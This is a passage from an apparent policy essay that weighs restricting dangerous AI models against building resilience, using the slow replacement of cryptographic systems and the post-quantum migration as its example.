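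Cryptography doesn't fit that division well. An attack on a cipher is a computer attack, but replacing the cipher can take as long as building a physical defence. The NSA estimates that replacement will take 20 years or more for national security systems, and some devices will need new hardware. Even a ten-year replacement would take 40 times as long as the three-month lag that Epoch AI measured.

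Resilience is still useful despite this objection, because people can start work before a dangerous model exists. NIST began its search for post-quantum schemes in 2016, when no one had a quantum computer that could break the existing ones. An organisation that has already moved to the new standards is much better protected if someone finds a weakness in the old ones, however they find it. Designers can also build devices that accept a new algorithm through a software update, which would avoid some future hardware replacements.

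Restriction is still useful while that work goes on, especially against attacks on systems that will take years to replace. But in these cases it would also have to last longest, and a single open-weight release could end it early.
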